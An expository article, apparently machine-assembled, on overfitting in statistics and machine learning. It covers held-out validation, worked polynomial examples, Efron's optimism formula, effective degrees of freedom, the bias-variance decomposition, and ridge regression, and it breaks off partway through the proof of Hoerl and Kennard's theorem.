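# Overfitting and regularisation: why fitting training data too closely harms prediction, and what limits the harm

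## Training error, error on new data, and noise

Overfitting is fitting a model so closely to one set of examples that its predictions for other cases get worse. Every finite set of examples contains both patterns that hold in new cases and accidental ones. Hanada's lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describe a photograph collection that happens to include a few white dogs and no white cats. A classifier fitted to it may learn to label white animals as dogs, which improves its score on the collection but causes errors on new white cats. Methods that limit overfitting are called regularisation. The problem occurs in regressions on a few dozen measurements and in neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

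### Outcomes, models and loss

Take an outcome $y$ that someone wants to predict from inputs $x$: the sale price of a house from its size and age, say. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write it as

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $f$ is a fixed, unknown function, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. The noise is random, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Even predictions made with the exact $f$ would be off by $\varepsilon$, so no predictor can have an average squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new cases.

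Noise in this sense includes faulty measurements and labelling mistakes, but also variation that the inputs don't explain. The textbook Deep Learning with Python gives the example of air pressure, where the same reading comes before rain on one day and a clear sky on another. Two people sorting photographs of bananas may also disagree about whether the same fruit is ripe. What counts as noise depends on the inputs. If a humidity reading is added, some of the variation in rainfall that looked random becomes predictable.

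A model is a family of functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. The straight line $\hat y = a + bx$ has two, and a polynomial of degree nine has ten. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, can have billions. Below, $n$ is the number of training examples, meaning those available for fitting, and $p$ is the number of predictors or parameters. A linear model has one coefficient per predictor, so the two counts are equal apart from the constant term.

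Fitting means choosing parameters that make a loss small on the $n$ examples. For numerical outcomes the usual loss is squared error, $(y-\hat y)^2$, and choosing coefficients to minimise its sum alone is called least squares. For categories the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

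Writing $L$ for the loss and $\hat f$ for the fitted model, there are two averages to keep apart:

$$\text{training error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, \hat f(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{error on new data} = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(y, \hat f(x)\big)\big].$$

The expectation on the right is taken over new examples from the same source. The error on new data is also called test error, out-of-sample error, generalisation error or risk. Fitting lowers the training error, but someone who wants predictions cares only about the error on new data.

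### Held-out data

Calculating the error on new data exactly would take complete knowledge of the source of the examples, which nobody has. In practice, people estimate it by keeping some examples out of the fitting and measuring the loss on those. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that this works because the fitted model does not depend on the held-out examples, so its average loss on them is an ordinary average over fresh cases. The training error is a biased estimate, normally too low, because the model was fitted to the same examples used to measure it.

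A validation set is used to choose between models, such as polynomials of different degrees or different network designs, and to decide when to stop training. A separate test set is used to measure the performance of the chosen model. Picking the best of twenty models by validation score partly selects for luck, so the winner's validation score is too good on average, and only untouched examples give a fair figure. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives typical shares of about 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and allows the test set to be used only once, at the end.

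Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, insist that the data be split into training and test sets before any other analysis. A common mistake is to use all the data to pick out the important variables and only then set aside a test set. By then the test examples have already influenced the model.

All of this assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A model fitted to one hospital's patients can have a low test error there and predict poorly at another hospital, and testing it on more held-out data from the first hospital would not reveal the problem.

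### Ten points, a line and a ninth-degree polynomial

If the true relation is $y = 2x$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, one possible set of outcomes at $x = 0, 1, \dots, 9$ is 0.9, 1.6, 5.2, 6.3, 6.9, 10.5, 11.2, 14.6, 14.6 and 17.8.

The least-squares line fitted to these points is $\hat y = 0.55 + 1.87x$. It runs close to the points without touching any of them, and its training error is 0.55. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, one for each point, so exactly one such curve passes through all ten, with a training error of zero. Judged by training error alone, the polynomial is the better model.

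| $x$ | True value $2x$ | Fitted line | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 8.5 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 655.1 |

The two fits nearly agree in the middle of the range, but the polynomial swings up and down towards the ends. It dips to 6.5 between the outcomes 14.6 at $x=8$ and 17.8 at $x=9$, and at $x=10$, one step past the last point, it predicts 655 where the true value is 20. An error this large is not unusual, because the polynomial's value at $x=10$ is a weighted sum of the ten outcomes. The weights alternate in sign and the largest is 252, so the polynomial greatly magnifies small amounts of noise in the outcomes. Over repeated draws of the noise, this prediction scatters around 20 with a standard deviation of about 430, compared with 0.7 for the line.

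The polynomial predicts worse than the line even at the ten original inputs, where it fits the training outcomes perfectly. If new outcomes were measured at those inputs, the mean squared error would average 1.14 for the line and 1.70 for the polynomial. The lowest possible average is 1, the variance of the noise.

Polynomials are an unusually extreme example because high powers of $x$ grow so fast outside the range of the data. The same thing happens more mildly with more points. Mehta and colleagues drew points from the line $y = 2x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, fitted them with polynomials of order one, three and ten, and tested the fits on points between 0 and 1.2. With ten points and no noise, all three predicted about equally well. With a hundred points and noise of variance 1, the tenth-order polynomial had the lowest training error but made the worst predictions.

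They then repeated the exercise with data from a tenth-order polynomial. With a hundred noisy points, the tenth-order fit was again the worst predictor, even though it now had the correct form. It predicted best only with ten thousand points, and then only up to about $x = 1.05$, just past the edge of the training range. So whether a model is too flexible depends on $n$ and $\sigma^2$ as well as on the true function.

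Irrelevant inputs do similar harm in neural networks. Deep Learning with Python describes a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, each with 784 pixel values. One copy of the data gets 784 extra columns of random numbers and the other gets 784 extra columns of zeros, neither of which carries any information about the digits. The book reports that the network trained with the random columns was about one percentage point less accurate on validation data than the one trained with zeros, because some of the random columns correlate by chance with the labels in the training set.

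### Two uses of the word "overfitting"

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise, as the ninth-degree polynomial does. Underfitting is the opposite problem, in which a model misses structure it could have used. Bandeira and colleagues attribute it to either a family of functions that is too narrow, such as straight lines for a quadratic relation, or a procedure that constrains the parameters too much. When a model underfits, its training and validation errors are usually both high and close together.

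Overfitting has no single agreed definition. Some authors, as in Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, say a model overfits when its error on test data is much larger than its error on training data. But some gap is normal. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) raises the question of how large the gap must be before a model counts as overfitted, and nobody has a general answer. In the ten-point example, the fitted line has a training error of 0.55 and an error of 1.14 on fresh outcomes at the same inputs, about twice as much, even though a straight line is exactly the right kind of model.

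Other authors define overfitting as a loss of predictive accuracy relative to some alternative. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) formally defines a model as overfitting if a simpler model in the same class fits the training data no better but has a lower error on new data. The course notes *Training and test errors, and model flexibility* give nearly the same definition.

The two usages can disagree. Suppose one image classifier gets 5% of its training images and 10% of new images wrong, while a larger one gets no training images and 8% of new images wrong. The larger classifier overfits more by the gap definition, because its gap is eight points rather than five, but it is still the better choice for prediction. Such cases are common in deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. According to Dive into Deep Learning, the best predictors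 there often do far better on training data than on held-out data.

From here on, overfitting means fitting the training data more closely in a way that lowers training error but raises error on new data. Diagnosing it requires comparing a model's training error and error on new data with those of a model that fits less closely, perhaps a simpler one or the same one earlier in training. The definition does not require a ranking of models by simplicity, which *What is overfitting?*, a short abstract on the philosophy of the subject, describes as usually "in the eye of the beholder".

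That abstract also attributes some apparent paradoxes to mixing the two usages. Some very large models interpolate noisy training data, meaning they fit it exactly, and still predict well. This is called "benign overfitting", which sounds contradictory only if you expect the simpler model to predict better. "Interpolation" is a clearer word for such exact fits because it leaves open whether the fit did any harm.

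An experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows overfitting in the sense used here by comparing a network with itself earlier in training. The network learned to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy training images, and was evaluated on 150 held-out ones. Its training loss fell throughout. Its validation loss, measured by cross-entropy, fell to 0.456 at epoch 277 (an epoch is one full pass through the training data) and then rose to 0.573 by epoch 400, so the overfitting happened in those last 123 epochs. At the end, the network classified all 12 training images correctly and 72.7% of the held-out ones.

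### Regularisation and the penalty strength

Faced with the ten points, an analyst could collect more data or switch to a lower degree. Both remedies have limits, since data cost money and the right degree is seldom known beforehand. Hanada describes a third course: start from a flexible model and add something to the fitting that suppresses the freedom it does not need. Regularisation is any change to the fitting procedure meant to lower error on new data, usually at the cost of a worse fit to the training data. The commonest form adds a penalty on large coefficients to the loss:

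$$\text{minimise}\quad \text{loss on the training data} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size of the coefficients}.$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and under squared error the fit is the least squares fit. A very large $\lambda$ flattens the model until it underfits. Useful values lie in between, but training error can't be used to choose one because it is always lowest at $\lambda = 0$. The choice requires held-out data or a theoretical estimate of the error on new data.

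The same value of $\lambda$ gives a different amount of regularisation in different methods. Ridge regression measures size by the sum of squared coefficients and the lasso by the sum of their absolute values, while weight decay shrinks a neural network's weights slightly towards zero at every training step. Dropout, which uses no penalty of this kind, switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training. Its setting is $q$, the probability of keeping a unit. Hanada's notes call this probability $p$, but here $p$ is the number of parameters.

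## How fitting noise raises error on new data

Every outcome in a training set contains some noise, and a procedure that fits its predictions to those outcomes also fits part of the noise. This lowers the training error and raises the error on new data. Under squared error, both effects can be calculated exactly, with short formulas in $n$, $p$ and $\sigma^2$ for least squares.

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, estimated how far the training error understates the true error. In one example, Efron fitted a model with two parameters to the 100 field goals an American football player attempted between 1969 and 1972. The model predicted from the distance whether each kick succeeded, and it got 31 wrong. Efron estimated that this error rate was only 1.2 percentage points too low, since 100 kicks is a lot of data for two parameters. When Efron fitted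 the same model to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated understatement grew to 6.6 points.

### The optimism formula

If we observed a fresh outcome $y_i^*$, with new noise, at each of the same $n$ inputs, the fitted model would usually predict the fresh outcomes less well than the ones it was fitted to. Efron called the expected gap between the two errors the optimism of the training error.

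The gap takes only a few lines to derive. Write $\hat y_i$ for the fitted value at input $x_i$, and expand both squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i^*-\hat y_i)^2 = \mathbb{E}[y_i^{*2}] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i^*\hat y_i] + \mathbb{E}[\hat y_i^2],$$

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 = \mathbb{E}[y_i^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i\hat y_i] + \mathbb{E}[\hat y_i^2].$$

The old and fresh outcomes have the same distribution, so the first terms on the right are equal, and the last terms are identical. Only the middle terms differ. The fresh outcome played no part in the fit, so it is independent of $\hat y_i$, and $\mathbb{E}[y_i^*\hat y_i]$ is just $\mathbb{E}[y_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]$. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $2\big(\mathbb{E}[y_i\hat y_i]-\mathbb{E}[y_i]\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]\big)$, which is twice the covariance of $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$. Averaging over the $n$ inputs gives

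$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

The covariance measures how strongly a fitted value follows its own outcome when the noise changes. If an analyst fixes the predictions before seeing any data, the covariances are zero and so is the optimism. If every prediction is the mean of all $n$ outcomes, each outcome has weight $1/n$, so every covariance is $\sigma^2/n$ and the optimism is $2\sigma^2/n$.

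The models that fit most closely interpolate, meaning that their fitted values equal the training outcomes. Each covariance is then $\sigma^2$, and the optimism is $2\sigma^2$. Their training error is zero, so their error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is also $2\sigma^2$. Half of this error is the noise in the fresh outcome, and the other half is the old noise that the model reproduces. Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that this holds for every interpolating model, however many parameters it has. Inputs recur in practice when, for instance, a survey records ages in a few broad bands. In such settings Curth regards fitting the training data too closely as a real concern.

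The derivation needs squared error and independent fresh outcomes, but it assumes nothing about the model, so the formula applies to a decision tree or a neural network as much as to a straight line. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) stress this generality in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. Efron also proved a version for yes-or-no outcomes that covers other measures of error, including the share of wrong predictions.

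The formula gives the average gap over repeated draws of the noise, and the gap in a single data set can be quite different. Efron simulated 100 data sets of 20 cases each, in which the training error rate averaged 25.4% and the true error rate 34.2%. The estimated optimism was close to the actual gap on average, but across the data sets its correlation with that gap was $-0.84$, so data sets with larger estimates tended to have smaller gaps.

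### Why least squares pays for each coefficient

For least squares the covariances have a simple sum. Put the inputs in a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and assume that no column is a combination of the others. The fitted values are then

$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The noise in one outcome is independent of the noise in the others, so the covariance of $y_i$ with $\hat y_i$ is $\sigma^2$ times the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H$. The diagonal entries of $H$ add up to $p$, because reordering the product inside the trace (the sum of the diagonal) turns $H$ into the $p \times p$ identity matrix. The optimism is therefore

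$$\frac{2\sigma^2 p}{n}.$$

Each extra coefficient adds $2\sigma^2/n$, whether or not its predictor has anything to do with the outcome.

The factor 2 is easiest to understand when the linear model is correct, so that $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$. Least squares then splits the noise $\varepsilon$ into two perpendicular parts. One part, $H\varepsilon$, goes into the fitted values and has average square $\sigma^2 p/n$. The other stays in the residuals, and its average square, $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, is the expected training error. The expected error on fresh outcomes is $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$, the sum of their own noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the average square of $H\varepsilon$. Fitting the noise therefore lowers training error by $\sigma^2 p/n$ and raises error on fresh outcomes by the same amount, so the gap between them is $2\sigma^2 p/n$.

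The ten points from the previous section can serve as a check. The squared noise in those ten outcomes averages 0.70. The straight line absorbed about 0.14 of this, which explains its error of 1.14 on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. The ninth-degree polynomial absorbed all 0.70, which explains its error of 1.70. Over many draws of the noise, the absorbed amount would average 0.2 for the line and 1 for the polynomial.

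In 1973 Mallows turned the formula into a practical correction, known as $C_p$, which adds $2\sigma^2p/n$ to the training error. On average, the total equals the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. Analysts usually estimate $\sigma^2$ by dividing the sum of squared residuals by $n-p$. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) includes an example of a fourth-degree polynomial, with five coefficients, fitted to 20 simulated points with noise of variance 2. Its training error was 1.99 and its error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs was 2.40. The gap of 0.41 is well below the average of 1 that the formula gives, which can easily happen with a single small data set.

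### When the number of coefficients is the wrong count

Dividing the sum of the covariances by $\sigma^2$ gives a quantity that statisticians call the effective degrees of freedom:

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

Least squares on $p$ predictors has $p$ degrees of freedom, and a model that interpolates $n$ training points has $n$. Patil and colleagues interpret values in between by comparison with least squares. Any procedure with 12 degrees of freedom has the same optimism as least squares on 12 predictors. The degrees of freedom depend on how a model is fitted as well as on its family of functions, so shrinking a linear model's coefficients with a penalty brings them below $p$.

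Searching through predictors raises the degrees of freedom above the number of fitted coefficients. Suppose there are ten uncorrelated candidate predictors, none related to the outcome, and the noise is Gaussian. An analyst who picks one in advance and fits its coefficient uses one degree of freedom. An analyst who tries all ten and keeps the one that fits best also ends up with a single coefficient, but the procedure has about 3.8 degrees of freedom. The chosen predictor is the one that happened to line up best with the noise, so its fitted values follow the noise more closely than those of a predictor picked in advance.

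*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares two ways of limiting the number of predictors in a model. Best subset selection tries the possible combinations and keeps the one with the lowest training error, while the lasso uses a penalty. When both keep the same number of predictors on average, training error generally understates error on new data by far more for best subset selection. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025), which uses the optimism formula to study step-by-step searches, adds that using the outcomes to choose the search settings also uses up degrees of freedom.

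Counting parameters can misstate the penalty for overfitting even without a search. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* describes simulations modelled on 200 transplant patients, using a logistic regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes) on 17 variables including the constant term. The standard approximation puts the penalty at 17 degrees of freedom, but estimates from resampling averaged about 23.

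### One hundred examples and up to ninety predictors

Most predictions are for cases whose inputs were not in the training set. Efron noted that these cases are harder to predict, because the training inputs are closer to the data used to fit the model. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, worked out how much harder they are for least squares.

Take a correct linear model with no constant term, and let the inputs be Gaussian with mean zero. The fitted coefficients miss the true ones by $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$. For a new input $x_0$, this gives the prediction a variance of

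$$\sigma^2\, x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0 .$$

Averaging over new inputs and over training sets brings in the mean of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, which has a known form for Gaussian inputs as long as $p < n-1$. The result is $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$. Adding the noise of the new outcome gives the full error:

$$\text{error at new inputs} = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

With $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the three errors are:

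| Predictors $p$ | Training error, $1-p/n$ | Error at the same inputs, $1+p/n$ | Error at new inputs, $1+p/(n-p-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 |

With ten predictors it makes almost no difference whether the inputs are old or new. With ninety, the error at new inputs is nearly six times the error at the old ones. At 98 predictors it would be 99, and at 99 the average is infinite. (With more predictors than examples, the fit is no longer unique and needs separate treatment.)

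Suppose now that only the first ten of the fifty predictors affect the outcome. The linear model with all fifty is still correct, with forty coefficients equal to zero, so the formula still applies. Adding the forty useless predictors makes the model overfit, entirely because it fits noise. The training error falls from 0.90 to 0.50, while the error at new inputs rises from 1.11 to 2.02.

The steep rise near $p=n$ comes from combinations of predictors that hardly vary within the training set. With ninety predictors and a hundred examples, some such combinations nearly always exist. Estimating their coefficients is like estimating the slope of a line from inputs bunched closely together, where a little noise tilts the line a long way. The tilt adds little error at the training inputs, where these combinations barely vary, but they vary more in new inputs, so the error there can be very large.

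Rosset and Tibshirani tested the formula in simulations with 100 examples and 50 predictors. It was extremely accurate for Gaussian inputs and very accurate for uniform ones, but for inputs with frequent extreme values, the extra variance was considerably higher than the formula gives. They also proved that, for least squares, the average error at new inputs is never lower than at the training inputs, as long as the noise is independent of the inputs. This holds even if the inputs aren't Gaussian or the true relationship isn't linear.

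### Bias and variance

So far the linear model has been correct. When it is not, predictions can be wrong for a second reason, and a standard calculation separates the two. Fix a new input $x_0$ and let $m(x_0) = \mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_0)]$ be the average prediction there over many training sets. The error of one prediction has three parts:

$$y_0-\hat f(x_0) = \varepsilon_0 + \big(f(x_0)-m(x_0)\big) + \big(m(x_0)-\hat f(x_0)\big).$$

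Square this and take the average. The new noise $\varepsilon_0$ has mean zero and is independent of the fit, so its products with the other parts average to zero. The middle part is a fixed number and the last part has mean zero, so their product averages to zero too. Three squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(y_0-\hat f(x_0)\big)^2 = \sigma^2 + \underbrace{\big(f(x_0)-m(x_0)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x_0)\big)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

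Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions from infinitely many training sets. Variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. In the ten-point example, the true relation was a straight line, which both the fitted line and the ninth-degree polynomial can represent, so neither had any bias and the polynomial's large scatter at $x = 10$ was all variance.

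Textbooks usually describe a trade-off in which more flexible models have less bias and more variance, so error on new data first falls and then rises as flexibility grows. Least squares can behave this way. Suppose there are 100 training examples, noise of variance 1, and fifty independent Gaussian predictors of variance 1. Ten predictors have a true coefficient of 0.3 and the other forty have 0.1. An analyst who knows beforehand which ten are strong can fit a model with none of the predictors, only those ten, or all fifty.

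| Predictors used | Squared bias | Variance | Error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Ten strongest | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.56 |
| All fifty | 0 | 1.02 | 2.02 |

The model with ten predictors leaves out forty real effects, yet it predicts better than the full, correct model when both are fitted to 100 examples. The omitted effects add 0.40 to the error as bias. They also act as extra noise during the fit, which raises the variance from 0.11 to 0.16. Estimating the forty weak coefficients from so few examples adds more error than leaving them out. With 1,000 examples, the full model predicts better, with an error of 1.05 against 1.41 for the smaller one.

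### Is there really a trade-off?

In the blog post *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) argues that the bias-variance decomposition does not imply a trade-off. The decomposition is an identity that always holds for squared error, because the cross terms average to zero, and it does not require one term to grow when the other shrinks. Recht adds that "there's nothing that prevents both terms from being zero". For example, if a linear relation has no noise, least squares recovers it exactly once there are at least as many independent examples as predictors, so bias and variance are both zero. For Recht, whether a list of models shows a trade-off depends on how one defines the models and their complexity.

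In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) start from the finding that test error keeps falling as neural networks get wider, without the expected rise. This goes against a claim Geman and colleagues made in 1992, and Neal and colleagues suggest that there may be no bias-variance trade-off with respect to width.

The trade-off in the table above follows from the variance formula for least squares with fewer predictors than examples. Each added coefficient raises the variance by more as $p$ approaches $n$, so adding a predictor with a weak enough effect lowers the squared bias by less than it raises the variance. The trade-off depends on the family of models and how they are fitted, so it has to be established for each case, which the decomposition alone can't do.

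Recht advises collecting as much data as possible, holding some of it out, finding many models that fit the rest exactly, and keeping the one with the lowest error on the held-out part. This is sensible for large data sets with little noise. It would be poor advice for the ten noisy points in the earlier example, because it would rule out the straight line, which does not fit the points exactly.

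Part of the disagreement is about what "complexity" means. *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, distinguishes less variable estimates from less complex ones. Its example is a hierarchical model, which estimates many groups together and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. This model is no simpler than least squares, but its predictions are more stable.

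### Nearest neighbours, with and without noise

Curth objects to the textbook account because of where error is measured. In Curth's view, much of the classical statistics literature was concerned with error on new outcomes at the training inputs, while machine learning is concerned with error at new inputs, where some of the familiar intuitions do not hold.

Curth tested this with a $k$-nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the outcome at a point by averaging the outcomes of the $k$ closest training examples. The most flexible version has $k=1$ and copies the outcome of the closest example, while the least flexible has $k=n$ and predicts the overall mean everywhere. The variance due to noise is $\sigma^2/k$, so it always falls as $k$ grows.

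The simulated data had 100 training examples, each with five inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true function was

$$f(x) = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20\left(x_3-\tfrac12\right)^2 + 10x_4 + x_5 .$$

When the noise had a standard deviation of 5 and the models were tested on fresh outcomes at the training inputs, bias grew and variance fell as $k$ increased, as textbooks describe. The $k=1$ model had no bias at these inputs because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. The error was lowest at an intermediate value of $k$.

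At new inputs, by contrast, the bias first fell as $k$ increased and only later rose. For $k$ from 1 to 10, making the model less flexible lowered both bias and variance, so there was no trade-off between them over that range.

This happens because a new input has no exact match in the training set. Suppose the true function is $f(x)=x$, with training inputs at 0 and 1 and a new input at 0.4. The nearest neighbour predicts 0, which is off by 0.4, while the average of both neighbours is 0.5, which is off by 0.1. Averaging more neighbours can bring their centre closer to the new point, but on a curved function averaging also adds its own error. Curth measured the two effects separately on a curved function and a linear one, and found that the mismatch between the new point and its neighbours had a much larger effect than the averaging error.

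Curth then removed the noise. The $k=1$ model now predicted perfectly at the training inputs, but an intermediate $k$ still gave the lowest error at new inputs. The $k=1$ model therefore overfits even when the data contain no noise.

This result is more likely when data are sparse, as they are with 100 examples and five inputs. With five inputs, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many examples, or 3,200 here. With one input, doubling the data halves the distance, so the bias of the $k=1$ model falls much faster as examples are added.

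Polynomials can fail in the same way, as Carl Runge showed in 1901. The function $1/(1+25x^2)$ is smooth and never exceeds 1. The tenth-degree polynomial through eleven evenly spaced, noise-free points on it from $-1$ to $1$ is off by as much as 1.9 near the ends. A flat line at the average of the eleven values is off by at most 0.75.

In both cases the model fills the gaps between examples badly because it doesn't match the true function. Noise can cause overfitting even without such a mismatch. In the least-squares example the linear model was exactly right, and the whole excess error, from 0.11 at ten predictors to 10 at ninety, was a multiple of $\sigma^2$ that would vanish without noise. Noise is therefore the main cause of overfitting, though a model can still overfit noise-free data when the examples are sparse and it connects them wrongly.

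## Ridge regression: shrinking all coefficients

With ninety predictors and a hundred examples, least squares does badly because some combinations of predictors hardly vary in the training set, and noise gives those combinations large coefficients. Ridge regression makes large coefficients costly. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j^2,$$

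where the first term is the sum of squared training errors and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Setting the gradient, $2(X^\top X+\lambda I)\beta-2X^\top y$, to zero gives the solution

$$\hat\beta_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\lambda=0$ this is least squares. For any positive $\lambda$ the inverse exists even when there are more predictors than examples, so ridge regression always has exactly one solution.

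Arthur Hoerl proposed the formula in 1962, and Hoerl and Kennard (1970) worked out its properties in *Ridge Regression*. They were concerned with industrial data with strongly related inputs, where least-squares coefficients were often far too large or had a sign that made no sense given the physics or chemistry of the process.

### One coefficient

When there is a single predictor whose squared training values sum to 1, and the noise variance is 1, the least-squares estimate $b$ is the true coefficient $\beta$ plus an error of variance 1. The ridge estimate is $b/(1+\lambda)$.

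If the true value is 1, least squares has a mean squared error of 1, all of it variance. Ridge with $\lambda=1$ halves the least-squares estimate $b$, so the ridge estimate averages 0.5 instead of 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.25. Halving $b$ also cuts the variance from 1 to 0.25, so the mean squared error falls to 0.5.

For a general true value and noise variance, the mean squared error is

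$$\frac{\lambda^2\beta^2+\sigma^2}{(1+\lambda)^2},\qquad\text{with derivative}\qquad \frac{2(\lambda\beta^2-\sigma^2)}{(1+\lambda)^3}.$$

The derivative is negative for small $\lambda$ and reaches zero at

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2},$$

the noise variance divided by the squared true value. The error there is $\sigma^2\beta^2/(\sigma^2+\beta^2)$, which is always below the least-squares error $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=1$:

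| True value $\beta$ | Least squares | Ridge, $\lambda=1$ | Best $\lambda$ | Ridge, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

A fixed $\lambda=1$ improves on least squares only when the true coefficient is smaller than about 1.7 in absolute value. For a coefficient of 3, even the ideal penalty removes only a tenth of the least-squares error, and $\lambda=1$ more than doubles it.

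### Combinations that barely vary

Suppose a training set records the size and number of rooms of 100 houses, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99. Their sum varies a lot from house to house, while their difference hardly varies. Dividing the sum and the difference by $\sqrt2$ makes the change of variables a rotation. The squared values of the scaled sum then add up to 199 over the training set, and those of the scaled difference add up to 1.

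A rotation of this kind exists for any $X$. It replaces the $p$ predictors by $p$ combinations that are uncorrelated in the training set, provided the predictors have mean zero. The sum of squares of combination $j$ is $d_j^2$, and $d_j$ is called a singular value of $X$. Because a rotation leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged, the ridge problem splits into $p$ separate one-coefficient problems. In each of them, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by

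$$\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}.$$

The least-squares coefficient on combination $j$ has variance $\sigma^2/d_j^2$, so ridge shrinks the noisiest coefficients most. With $\lambda=10$, it multiplies the coefficient on the houses' sum by 0.95 and the one on their difference by 0.09. If the noise variance is 1, this reduces the variance of the second coefficient from 1 to 0.008.

*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) describes how to get the ridge solution from ordinary least-squares software by adding $p$ invented examples to the data. Each has a different predictor equal to $\sqrt\lambda$, with the other predictors and the outcome equal to zero. For the houses, the two invented examples barely affect the slope along the sum, because the data already vary a lot in that direction. Along the difference, they outweigh the real data by ten to one.

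Shrinking every coefficient by the same factor works less well than ridge regression when the inputs are unevenly spread. Hastie simulated 100 examples with 54 predictors that explained 77% of the variance in the outcome. The least-squares coefficients were far from the true ones, but a well-chosen ridge penalty brought them much closer. The James-Stein estimate, which shrinks every coefficient by the same factor, did poorly on the same data.

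### Effective degrees of freedom

For ridge, the effective degrees of freedom have a simple form, since the fitted values are a sum over the $p$ combinations, each shrunk by its own factor:

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ every factor is 1 and the sum is $p$, as for least squares. The house model with $\lambda=10$ has two coefficients but only 1.04 degrees of freedom, so its training error understates its prediction error by about as much as in a one-predictor regression. A combination that the data determine well contributes nearly one degree of freedom, according to *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025), and a combination with $d_j^2$ far below $\lambda$ contributes almost nothing.

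### Hoerl and Kennard's theorem

The total coefficient error is the expected sum of squared differences between the estimated and true coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that, if least squares has a unique solution, then for any true coefficients and any amount of noise, some positive $\lambda$ gives a lower total coefficient error than least squares.

The proof uses the one-coefficient calculation. Let $\alpha_j$ be the true coefficient on combination $j$. Adding up the squared bias and variance of all $p$ coefficients gives

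$$E(\lambda)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\lambda^2\alpha_j^2+\sigma^2d_j^2}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^2},\qquad E'(\lambda)=2\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{d_j^2(\lambda\alpha_j^2-\sigma^2)}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^3}.$$

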